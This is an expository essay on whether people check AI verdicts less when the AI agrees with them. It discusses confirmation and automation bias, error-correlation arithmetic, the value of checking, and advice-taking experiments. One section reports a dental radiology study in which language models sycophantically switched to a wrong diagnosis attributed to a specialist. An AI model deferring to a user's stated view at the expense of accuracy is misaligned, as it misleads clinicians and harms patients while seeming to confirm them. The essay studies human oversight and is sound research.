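# Does human scrutiny of AI verdicts depend on whether they confirm expectations?

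## The question, its terms and how scrutiny is measured

Hospitals, government agencies, audit firms and software companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to produce a first answer on individual cases, then ask a person to check it. The person may be a radiologist reading a scan, an official looking over a risk score or a programmer approving a coding agent's work. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician as the "final filter" and warns that this arrangement relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. One suspected reason for the inconsistency is that people check an AI's answer less when it confirms what they expected.

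A radiologist might examine a chest X-ray, see no tumour, and then open an AI result that reads "normal". She can sign the report at once or check the film again. If the AI had marked a spot in the left lung, she would very likely have checked again. But if the film contains a small tumour that she and the AI both missed, their agreement gives her no reason to look again, and the patient goes home undiagnosed.

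An AI's verdict is its output on one case, such as a diagnosis, flag, score or clearance. The prior judgement is what the reviewer believed before seeing the verdict. Scrutiny is the effort she spends testing the verdict, and reliance is how far her final decision follows it. Her signature doesn't show how much scrutiny the verdict received, since she can follow it after an hour of checking or after none.

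### Agreeing, reassuring and wanted verdicts

The verdict "normal" confirmed the radiologist's expectations in more than one way. It was an agreeing verdict because it matched her prior judgement, and a reassuring verdict because it meant that nothing was wrong and nobody had to act. It was probably also a wanted verdict, because she hoped the patient was well and had a pile of films to get through. If she checked less than she should have, we can't tell from this case which of these was the reason.

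A verdict can match what the reviewer believed, reassure them or please them without doing all three. If a radiologist sees a tumour and the AI marks the same one, the verdict agrees with her but is neither reassuring nor welcome. If she suspects a shadow and the AI returns "normal", the verdict is reassuring but contradicts her. A fraud investigator who thinks a claim is honest, but needs one more case to meet a target, may be pleased when the AI flags it, even though the flag is an alarm and contradicts the investigator's belief. Many reviewers have no prior judgement for a verdict to agree with. A programmer who asks an agent to repair a fault and is told that all tests pass may be reassured and pleased, but he usually has no opinion yet on the new code.

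In cancer screening, nearly everyone is healthy and the readers know it, so a verdict of "normal" almost always matches what the reader expected. Comparing how readers treat normal and abnormal verdicts therefore can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of reassurance.

### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes how doctors with this bias give more weight to data that support their initial diagnosis and overlook or dismiss the rest. A colleague who endorses a mistaken diagnosis can strengthen the bias just as an AI can.

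Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. An omission error occurs when a user overlooks a problem that the system failed to flag, and a commission error occurs when a user acts on the system's incorrect advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both from aviation and task monitoring, and of automation bias in AI-assisted diagnosis. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of omission. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes around suspected nodules, and later read them again without boxes. Twelve of the X-rays had a nodule but no box from the simulated system. One radiologist got 8 of these right when reading alone and 2 with the simulated system, though the other two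 did slightly better with it.

Automation complacency, a related term, means poor monitoring of a system, especially one that is usually right. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of older automated systems and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

Confirmation bias and automation bias both predict less checking when the AI agrees with the reviewer. On confirmation bias, AHRQ says that output reinforcing a clinician's suspicion "may be scrutinized less thoroughly". But a reviewer who defers to machines would also check less, so a drop in checking after agreement cannot by itself show which bias is at work. When the AI disagrees, the two biases predict different reliance. Under confirmation bias the reviewer discounts the verdict and keeps her own answer, while under automation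 bias she gives up her answer and takes the AI's. The predictions about scrutiny are less clear, because a reviewer attached to her diagnosis might dismiss a contradicting verdict at a glance or search the case closely for grounds to reject it.

If the AI judges a case normal, automation bias would lead the reviewer to check too little whatever she believed beforehand, while confirmation bias would do so only if she already thought the case was normal. On these definitions, neither bias concerns what she would like to be true.

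People can also give an AI's estimate substantial weight without being biased. In the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and the AI's figure influenced their final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did. The paper treats this as anchoring, in which a number pulls later estimates towards it. But a sensible person would also give equal weight to two estimates of similar quality, so the weighting alone does not show that the pathologists checked too little.

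### Who was right before the advice, and what happened after

Rosenbacke's (2025) doctoral thesis on doctors and AI, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, sorts errors by who was right before the reviewer saw the AI's verdict. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler had applied this scheme to skin cancer diagnosis in a 2024 comment in *Nature Communications*, which named three errors. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, called the three errors an incomplete picture and added a fourth, along with the four ways of ending up correct. In the names of these categories, "true" and "false" refer to whether the AI was right, and "confirmation" and "conflict" to whether its verdict matched the reviewer's judgment.

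| Before the advice | Situation | Reviewer keeps the answer | Reviewer changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right, AI right | True confirmation | Correct | True confirmation error |
| Reviewer right, AI wrong | False conflict | Correct | False conflict error |
| Reviewer wrong, AI right | True conflict | True conflict error | Correct |
| Reviewer wrong, AI wrong | False confirmation | False confirmation error | Correct |

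The radiologist who missed the tumour along with the AI is in the bottom row. The oddest cell is the true confirmation error, in which a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis that the AI has supported. It made up just under 4% of the cases that Wies and colleagues counted, and they suspect that unrealistic explanations from the AI may be the cause. Other studies have also used the full grid, including *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, which is about lung cancer.

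The grid fits only questions with two possible answers, such as melanoma or harmless mole. With more than two, the reviewer and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, a case the grid doesn't include. With a continuous estimate, someone has to decide how close the two answers must be to count as agreement.

Wies and colleagues also go too far in describing the correctness of doctor and AI as independent because the doctors made their first diagnosis without advice. This means the AI could not have influenced that diagnosis, but doctor and AI may still misdiagnose the same difficult moles. The study's data suggests that they do, since both were wrong in 150 of 1,508 cases, where unrelated errors would have produced about 100. Errors that overlap more than chance would produce are called correlated errors, and they fill the bottom row of the grid.

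Much research on reliance leaves out cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used an approach based on disagreement. It measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they were wrong, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI's verdict is wrong. The approach gives "N/A" for initial agreement, so a study that used only these measures could not detect false confirmation.

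Even in studies that do look at agreement, fewer changed answers after agreement do not necessarily mean that people checked less, because answers that match the AI's are usually already right. Suppose that a reviewer and an AI are each right in 80% of cases and that their errors are independent. They will agree on 68% of cases, and both will be right in 94% of those. If the reviewer then rechecks every case equally hard and always finds the truth, she will change about 6% of her answers after agreement and 50% after disagreement.

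Interviews can help measure scrutiny, but they need careful reading. One doctor in Rosenbacke's study said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning." Rosenbacke takes this as a sign that the doctor investigated no further after the AI's confirmation. That may be right, but the remark is about changing an answer, and a doctor who had looked again and found nothing new could also have said it. Another doctor spoke more directly about effort, saying that when the AI disagrees, "maybe one has to consider some additional inputs".

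A better test compares how many wrong answers people keep after an AI agrees with them with how many they keep after a second look without AI. People miss some of their mistakes on a second look even without AI, so only the additional wrong answers they keep after the AI agrees are evidence that its agreement reduced scrutiny.

### What the measures of scrutiny record and miss

Time is the easiest measure of scrutiny to record, but it can be hard to interpret. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on a case when the AI agrees with them and 35 when it disagrees, they may use the extra 15 seconds to re-examine the case. They may equally use them to decide whom to believe or how to justify overruling the AI, which they only need to do when there is a conflict. Difficult cases also take longer and produce more disagreement, so difficulty could account for some of the gap. Reviewers would also need to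 read comparable cases without a verdict to show whether agreement shortened the checking or disagreement lengthened it.

People can spend less time checking without checking less well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested displays meant to help people verify the work of AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. With the new design, participants found errors faster, with no meaningful effect on accuracy. They also reported more confidence, so confidence was a poor guide in this study to how well people had checked.

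Eye tracking is a more direct measure of what the reviewer examined. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) when their diagnosis matched the AI's and 19.6 when it did not. At about 0.3 seconds per fixation, the difference is less than two seconds. It fits the idea that people look less when an AI agrees with them, but the cause is unclear. The dermatologists gave a single diagnosis with the AI's already visible, so some who agreed with it may have first held a different view. Lesions that the dermatologists disagreed about among themselves also drew slightly more fixations. More experienced dermatologists made fewer, probably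 because they knew where to look. The equipment also matters. When dermatologists agreed with the AI, webcams registered 8.2 fixations and a dedicated tracker, used with a different group, registered 19.4.

Matsumoto and colleagues used finer measures, including how long readers looked at the nodule and how much of the lung their gaze covered. Their three radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer per film with the AI's boxes than without and covered more of the lung, contrary to the expectation that AI makes people look less. However, the comparison included only films with a correctly marked nodule. All three radiologists also read with the boxes first, so some of the extra time may have come from unfamiliarity with the films and the task.

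People can also look at something without noticing it. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

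Researchers can also count a reviewer's actions, such as opening records, searching and running tests. These counts miss mental checks and treat useless checks the same as good ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that could have exposed the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly reports from interviews that users may keep prompting an agent and approving its actions while attending only to whether it has finished or whether the result looks plausible. A search that shows the bias under study can also be counted as scrutiny if researchers only tally the sources opened. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Mendel and colleagues in which 13% of psychiatrists searched for information in a way that favoured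 their first diagnosis.

A request for a second opinion is a clearer sign of doubt, but whether reviewers make one also depends on whether a colleague is free and whether local rules require it after a disagreement. A colleague who already knows that the reviewer and the AI reached the same diagnosis may do little more than agree, which would make the second opinion a weak check.

Planting wrong verdicts and counting how many reviewers catch comes closest to testing whether their checking works. The count depends on skill as well as effort, since an expert may spot at a glance an error that a novice may miss after ten minutes. It also needs a baseline without AI, because reviewers make some of the same errors on their own. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), readers wrongly called healthy chest X-rays abnormal in 80 to 86% of readings when the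 AI's verdict was falsely "abnormal", but also in 51% of readings without AI.

Repetition weakens the method further. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, review research on the failure to notice visible but unexpected things. They point out that an experiment on this usually gets only one clean trial, because people who know something odd may appear start to watch for it. People could start to watch for faulty verdicts in the same way. One user in *Looks Fine to Me* recalled that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. An experimenter who plants many errors may therefore make reviewers more watchful than they would be at work.

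## How much checking agreement with an AI justifies

A reviewer who checks less after an AI agrees with her may be acting sensibly. When two fairly accurate judges separately reach the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right than either judge's answer alone, so a further check is less likely to find an error. How much less likely depends on how accurate the judges are and how often they make the same mistakes.

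### How often an agreed answer is wrong

Suppose a reviewer answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly, an AI answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent, meaning the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the reviewer is. Both will be right in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) and both wrong in 2% (0.2 × 0.1). A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so they also agree when both are wrong. They agree on 74% of cases in total and are wrong in 2.7% of those (2 ÷ 74). They disagree on the other 26%. The AI is wrong and the reviewer right in 8% of all cases (0.8 × 0.1), so the AI is wrong in 31% of disagreements (8 ÷ 26).

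Now suppose that each is as accurate as before, but that they are wrong together on 8% of cases instead of 2%.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 78% |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 18% | 12% |
| Only the AI wrong | 8% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 8% |
| Reviewer and AI agree | 74% | 86% |
| AI wrong when they agree | 2.7% | 9.3% |
| AI wrong when they disagree | 31% | 14% |
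| Share of the AI's errors that fall inside agreement | 20% | 80% |

The AI is wrong in 10% of cases in both columns. With independent errors, the reviewer's agreement cuts the chance that a given verdict is wrong from 10% to 2.7%. With correlated errors, the chance only falls to 9.3%, so her agreement is almost no evidence for the verdict. The agreement still gives her some reason to feel reassured about her own answer, which had a 20% chance of being wrong before she saw the AI's.

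If this reviewer checks every disagreement perfectly and no agreements, she catches 80 of the AI's 100 errors per 1,000 cases in the first column and 20 in the second. If she counts only the errors she found, she will estimate the AI's accuracy at 92% in the first column and 98% in the second, when it is 90% in both. She will therefore overestimate an AI's accuracy more if it tends to make the same mistakes she does.

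An 8% overlap in errors is severe, four times what independence would produce. In the skin cancer diagnoses that Wies and colleagues counted, doctor and AI were both wrong about one and a half times as often as independence would predict. At that ratio, joint errors here would be 3%, and 3.9% of agreed answers would be wrong. The ratio comes from one dataset, and the overlap could be larger where an AI has learned from labels by people who share the reviewer's habits, or where poor images mislead both.

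An organisation that knows both accuracies can work out how often the two err together from how often they agree. In the example, they would agree on 74% of cases if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 86%, joint errors exceed the independent level by half the difference, or six percentage points. But the accuracies have to come from a trustworthy standard applied to agreed cases too, so an organisation that looks for errors only in disagreements can't make this calculation.

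The 2.7% is also an average, and the actual error rate depends heavily on which verdict the reviewer and the AI agree on. Suppose one person in 100 has a disease, errors are independent, and the reviewer and the AI are each as accurate on sick people as on healthy ones. When both say "normal", they are wrong about 3 times in 10,000. When both say "disease", they are wrong 73% of the time, because healthy people are so common that joint false alarms outnumber joint detections.

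How much checking an agreement justifies also depends on how confident the reviewer was. If she was 60% sure of her answer and an independent AI with 90% accuracy agrees, the answer still has a 7% chance of being wrong. If she was 99% sure, the chance is about 0.1%. This assumes that she judges her own certainty well and that the AI does equally well on cases she finds hard, which is often untrue.

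### What a check is worth

A low chance of error doesn't by itself make a check pointless, since some errors are expensive and some checks are cheap. The value of a check is

(chance that the verdict is wrong) × (chance that the check finds the error) × (cost of the error) − (cost of the check),

where the first term is the chance given what the verdict says and whether the reviewer agrees with it.

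Suppose a check costs £10 and finds half of all errors, and an undetected error costs £500. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 4%. If errors are independent, checking an agreed answer loses about £3 on average, while checking a disagreement gains about £67. If errors are correlated, checking an agreed answer gains about £13. So even with the same AI accuracy and costs, the same reviewer should check agreed answers when errors are correlated but not when they are independent.

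After a disagreement, the first term should be the chance that the answer she is about to act on is wrong. The £67 figure applies if she would otherwise follow the AI. If she would keep her own answer, the chance that it is wrong is 69%, assuming her errors and the AI's are independent, and a check is worth much more.

The second term may also fall after agreement. The cases that reviewer and AI both get wrong are likely to be hard, and a reviewer who looks at the same image again may miss the error for the same reason she did the first time. If her check finds only a fifth of these errors, checking agreed answers in the correlated example loses about 70 pence a case. A different test or reader might still be worth paying for. The formula also leaves out the harm done when a check leads someone to abandon a right answer, as some doctors did in the true confirmation errors that Wies and colleagues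 counted.

Reviewers may also skip checks because they bear the cost of checking and somebody else bears the cost of the error. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, modelled a worker who can accept an AI's answer or solve the case herself. She earns a reward for a correct answer, pays a penalty for a wrong one and spends effort if she solves the case. To maximise her own gain, she accepts the AI's answer whenever

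AI's accuracy ≥ her accuracy − effort ÷ (reward + penalty).

If the effort is worth 1 unit and the reward and penalty add up to 10, a worker will accept the AI's answer unless her accuracy is more than 10 percentage points higher than the AI's. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance and stress that it can arise even when the worker is fully rational and has perfect information. She is right to save the effort if the reward and penalty reflect everything at stake, but she will check too little if a patient bears most of the harm from a wrong answer.

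Holstein and colleagues then tested whether payment could correct this. They asked 180 people to classify 30 distorted images with AI advice. Some could earn a bonus for classifying an image correctly on their own, but only when the AI's confidence was low. This reduced overreliance and improved joint performance. A fixed bonus on every image led people to pursue the bonus in ways that reduced accuracy. The model doesn't cover a worker who already has an answer and finds that the AI agrees, but her incentive to skip the check would be similar.

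### The defence of uneven scrutiny

Several scholars have argued that it can be reasonable to check contrary evidence harder than agreeable evidence, even though this looks like confirmation bias. Their arguments come from debates that began with political opinions and news and did not concern AI.

Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, questioned the common view that people resist political information they dislike. Their formal model covers both biased learning and Bayesian learning, in which people revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. They used it to identify when people who take in evidence unevenly, and even grow further apart in their views, may still be following those rules. They concluded that most studies presented as evidence of biased learning were "either theoretically indeterminate or consistent with a Bayesian model". Bartels (2002),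 in *Beyond the Running Tally*, quotes and disputes this conclusion.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, argue that someone who doesn't know how good a source is should think better of it when its reports match what she already had reason to believe. Suppose a radiologist is 90% sure a film is normal. Her hospital has bought an AI that is equally likely to be a good product, right 95% of the time, or a poor one, right 60% of the time. If the AI returns "normal", the chance that it is the good product rises from 50% to 60%. If it returns "tumour", the chance falls to 25%. It is reasonable, not closed-minded, for her to trust the AI less after it disagrees with her, because a poor product would contradict a well-founded opinion more often than a good one would.

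The next step is easy to get wrong. After the "tumour" verdict, she should be 72% sure that the film is normal. But if she first lowers her rating of the AI because it contradicted her, and then uses that lower rating to weigh the same verdict against her original 90%, she will end up 80% sure. That is too high because she has used her prior judgement twice, once to lower the AI's rating and once to judge the film. The lower rating is right for the AI's next verdict, but she can't also use it to discount the verdict that led to it.

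Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, similarly objects that favoring evidence that fits an existing belief makes conclusions depend on the order in which evidence arrives. If two equally reliable authorities give opposite answers, a person who believes the first and discounts the second for contradicting it would have reached the opposite conclusion had she consulted them in reverse order. A doctor who discounts whichever of two equally good tests comes back second makes the same mistake. Kelly was responding to the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper. In their experiment, people with opposed views on whether the death penalty deters murder read the same mixed evidence and ended up further apart, but the psychologists saw nothing wrong in giving more credence to studies that fit a well-founded belief.

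Kelly defends spending more effort on contrary evidence, because he thinks that how much to scrutinise something is a practical question. Time spent on one argument can't be spent on another, and a person with a flight to catch may reasonably stop. Scientists work much harder to explain anomalies than to find new explanations for results their theory already covers, and few people call this irrational. Whether it is reasonable to reject a verdict depends on how the prior belief enters the reasoning. If a radiologist dismisses the AI's mark because she has already decided that the film is normal, she is being dogmatic. If the mark makes her look harder and she sees that the "nodule" is the shadow of a nipple, she has a good reason to reject it, even though she would not have looked so closely at a verdict she agreed with.

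The value-of-a-check formula supports this defence when errors are independent, because disagreements are then over ten times as likely as agreements to contain an AI error. With the correlated errors in the table, the chance of an AI error is 14% for disagreements and 9.3% for agreements, which would justify checking disagreements only slightly more. A reviewer who rarely checks cases where she and the AI agree would need a reason to think their errors are mostly independent.

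Kelly also accepts that uneven scrutiny skews people's evidence, because they find the flaws in evidence against their beliefs but miss those in evidence for them. He argues that someone who doesn't know this may reasonably trust what she has found, but anyone who does know should become less confident in the beliefs that uneven scrutiny has favored. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) reads him as committed to the view that uneven scrutiny is rational as a practice, though this correction is an important condition on that view. A reviewer who has spent a year checking mainly the AI verdicts she disagreed with should not treat the lack of known errors in the others as evidence that they were right.

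### Judging an AI by how often it agrees

Reviewers often have little besides agreement by which to judge an AI. A company may not publish the AI's accuracy for the local patients, and the outcome of a case may take years to appear. But a reviewer can notice how often the AI agrees with her, and if their errors are independent, this tells her something about its accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the formula. If a person is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of cases and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. She can tell the two advisers apart, but a 20-point difference in their accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement.

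Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people judge advisers this way. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, chose the one with more dots and stated their confidence. They then heard the opinion of a simulated human adviser, represented by a photograph and a recorded voice, and could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Half the participants in each experiment heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

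In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Even without feedback, more accurate advisers changed people's confidence more. The second experiment, with another 46 participants, separated accuracy from agreement. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, mostly because she often repeated the participant's mistakes. She agreed with about 79% of the participant's right answers and 83% of the wrong ones, so her agreement should have made people very slightly less confident. Another adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time, because she was usually right when the participant was wrong.

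Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and their ratings did not reliably distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. Accuracy did affect how far an adviser moved their confidence, but less than agreement did. With feedback, accuracy affected trust more than agreement did. Yet when two advisers were equally accurate, even participants who received feedback preferred the one who agreed with them more often, although the other was, if anything, more informative. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest confirmation bias as a possible reason.

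Their third experiment, with 48 participants in the analysis, used three advisers who were all right 70% of the time and agreed equally often, but differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed mostly when they were already confident, though her lead over one of the other two was too small to be reliable. With feedback, the same adviser received the lowest ratings. She was the least useful of the three because people least needed support when they were already sure. The groups were small, about two dozen people each, but the reversal fits the idea that people without feedback use their own confidence as a stand-in for the truth.

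Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found a similar pattern with advice from a machine. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their partner again. Each worker made a prediction, saw the model's and then gave a final answer. For each of the first 20 cases, most people in a pilot study had confidently given the same answer. Different groups saw models that matched this majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, and all three models were right on 70%. On the next ten cases, which people found hard, every group saw the same predictions.

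Workers who had seen more agreement followed the model more on these later cases, including those where it was wrong. They also rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable. The difference between the lowest and highest agreement groups was small to moderate.

The majority answer was right on 14 of the first 20 cases. The model that always matched it made the same six mistakes, so comparing answers with it could not reveal any of them. The model that matched the majority on only eight cases was right on those eight and on all six that the majority got wrong. People followed this model least, although it would have been a much better second opinion.

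In a second experiment, 466 participants learned the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. This accuracy affected how much they then relied on the model, but its earlier agreement with them had no overall effect. Among those told that the model was 80% accurate, people who had often disagreed with it relied on it slightly more, though the difference could have been due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these people began to doubt their own judgement. If so, their inference was sound, because frequent disagreement with a model that is usually right is evidence that you are often wrong.

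The third experiment, with 402 people, varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. People relied on the model less after disagreeing with it on cases they were confident about, but only if they had also been confident on the cases where they agreed with it. This result is weaker than the others because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model. Lu and Yin therefore analysed only the 308 people with lower levels of agreement, and this selection could have made the groups differ in other ways.

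These studies show how a reviewer could come to think that an AI needs little checking when it merely shares her errors. They measured trust and reliance rather than scrutiny, so they don't show that people looked less carefully at the cases.

Feedback had a similar effect in the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants learned the correct answers as they went, and within a few rounds they adjusted how much they relied on a language model based on its accuracy. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare outside the laboratory, since the results of financial or career advice can come late and some questions never get a settled answer.

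Agreement between the types of data an AI uses can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that combined several types of data and showed users whether those types pointed to the same answer. The advice was right 75% of the time whether the types agreed or conflicted, but people followed it more when the types agreed. The paper warns that one model may process all the data, in which case the agreement provides no independent support. It also cites earlier work in which people treated dependent sources as independent confirmation even after being told that only independent support should count.

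### When the AI has seen the reviewer's opinion

All the calculations so far assume that the AI reached its verdict without knowing the reviewer's. That assumption no longer holds if a dentist tells a language model what she suspects before asking for a diagnosis. Language models tend to shift their answers towards a user's stated views at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. One suspected cause is training that rewards answers users rate highly. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news outlets similarly slant reports towards what customers already believe, because customers take this as a sign of quality.

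Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, measured sycophancy in five models available in March 2026. They wrote 200 cases in Turkish, half with images, and gave each to every model three times in separate sessions. The first prompt contained only the case. The second added that the finding was thought to be associated with a particular diagnosis, which was plausible but wrong. The third attributed the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist radiologist.

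Average accuracy fell from 58.8% with the neutral prompt to 35.5% when the wrong diagnosis came from a specialist. Every model did worse. Gemini 3 lost 32.5 percentage points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.5. ChatGPT-5.3 switched to the specialist's wrong diagnosis in about 52% of the cases it had diagnosed correctly with the neutral prompt.

The researchers asked each question once and left the models' extended reasoning modes off. Some answers might have changed on a second try even without a hint, and the models might have resisted better with more reasoning. But chance can't easily explain why the models gave the same wrong diagnosis so much more often when it came from a specialist. Other studies that Geduk and colleagues cite found rates of sycophancy from about 7% to 58%, depending on the task, who the user claimed to be and whether the user kept pressing, so no single rate describes language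 models.

A model is arguably right to give weight to a specialist's opinion, since that opinion is real evidence and a human colleague would do the same. Every hint in the study was wrong, so the results don't show how often deferring to specialists would have helped. But if the model's verdict partly repeats the specialist's opinion, it isn't an independent second opinion, and she counts her own view twice when she treats the match as confirmation.

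Suppose the 90% accurate AI from the earlier example now sees the reviewer's answer, repeats it in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest. They will agree on 87% of cases, and the agreed answer will be wrong in 12.6% of those, compared with 2.7% for the independent AI. She will still be wrong in 69% of disagreements, as she was with the independent AI, because the AI disagrees only when it has judged for itself. If the AI always repeats her answer, agreement gives her no new information, and her chance of being wrong stays at 20%.

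To allow for this, the reviewer would have to discount agreement heavily while taking disagreement as seriously as before. The models' stated confidence would not have helped her much in the dental study. It was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it fell from 89.6% to 76.7% when a specialist endorsed the wrong diagnosis, which was a smaller drop than the drop in accuracy. Geduk and colleagues did not test how the answers affected users' confidence, but the dot experiments give some reason for concern. When people got no feedback, advisers who usually agreed with them had more influence on their confidence, even when the advisers had little to add.

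## Experiments in which an AI agrees or disagrees with a diagnosis

Researchers usually study agreement by asking people for a diagnosis, showing them an AI's verdict and then asking for the diagnosis again. They can tell from the first diagnosis whether the AI agreed with the person. This method measures reliance on the AI better than it measures scrutiny of its verdicts.

### Changed answers, confidence and time

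*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 81 lay people and a simulated symptom checker. Each participant read eight short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded voice then recommended a diagnosis and gave two or three sentences of reasons. By design, the recommendation matched the participant's choice in four cases and contradicted it in four. Participants then chose and rated their confidence again. The researchers mainly tested whether a human-like voice would sway people more than a machine-like one, and they detected no difference.

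Participants changed their diagnosis in 148 of 324 trials (45.7%) when the voice contradicted it and in 4 of 324 (1.2%) when the voice confirmed it. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.96 points after a confirmation and fell by 0.09 after a contradiction. They took 1.82 times as long over their final choice after a contradiction as after a confirmation (the raw averages were 6.0 and 2.7 seconds).

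Changed answers and confidence show how far people relied on the verdict. Only the time result bears on scrutiny, and it is weak evidence. Timing started after the recording finished, so it excluded any thinking people did while they listened. For their second choice, participants saw the answer and confidence screens again but not the symptoms, so they had little except memory to check the recommendation against. Every case also came with a recommendation, so the time difference could mean that disagreement slowed people down rather than that agreement made them hurry.

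The researchers are not doctors and did not score any diagnosis as right or wrong. Their results therefore can't show whether people changed their answers too often after the AI disagreed or too rarely after it agreed.

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found a similar preference among mental-health professionals and students. Participants made a preliminary diagnosis from a written case and then saw a mock AI's triage recommendation. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. This is again evidence about how much people rely on an AI's verdict, not how closely they scrutinise it.

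### When the answer is a number

When the answer is a number, an AI can agree with a reviewer more or less closely. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model that detected cells very accurately in about half the images and made more errors in the rest. In each round, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown for half the images.

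Rosbach and colleagues looked for false confirmation by selecting cases in which the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure were both wrong by more than 5 percentage points, in the same direction, and within 15 points of each other. In these 78 cases, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 in the expert's final estimate, and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. In 139 cases where the two were more than 15 points apart, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.43 and the expert's first estimate 0.47. The experts were also more confident when the AI's figure was close to their own (3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 when it was not). The researchers conclude that the experts showed confirmation bias.

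The two-week gap makes this less certain. Few experts can have remembered their first figures, so the AI could only have confirmed the fresh impression they formed that day. The analysis also left out every final estimate within 5 points of the truth, so it excluded experts who looked again and corrected their mistakes. When two figures are close together, it is also hard to tell statistically which one the final estimate followed.

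Giving less weight to an AI's figure can also be sensible when it is far from one's own. If the AI's figure is 80% and an experienced pathologist's is 30%, one of them has probably made a gross error, and she may have good reason to think it was the AI. Whether she gives such figures too little weight depends on how often they are right, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

The countdown led the experts to rely more on the AI. They moved on average 55% of the way towards its figure, instead of 49%. It also weakened the relationship that Rosbach and colleagues used as their first sign of confirmation bias. Each extra point between an expert's first estimate and the AI's figure left the final estimate 0.56 points further from the AI's, compared with 0.65 points without the countdown. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias. They suggest that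 automation bias took over instead, because rushed experts followed the AI whether or not it matched their own view.

The weaker relationship may simply be the same rise in reliance measured in a second way, with no change in confirmation bias. An expert who always moved 35% of the way towards the AI's figure, however distant it was, would produce a slope of 0.65, and one who always moved 44% of the way would produce a slope of 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues recognise that moving a fixed share of the way could produce such a slope, and they compared close and distant figures for this reason. But they relied on the slopes to assess the effect of time pressure.

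Extra time may still help people reject wrong verdicts. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people given 25 seconds per decision disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often than people given 10.

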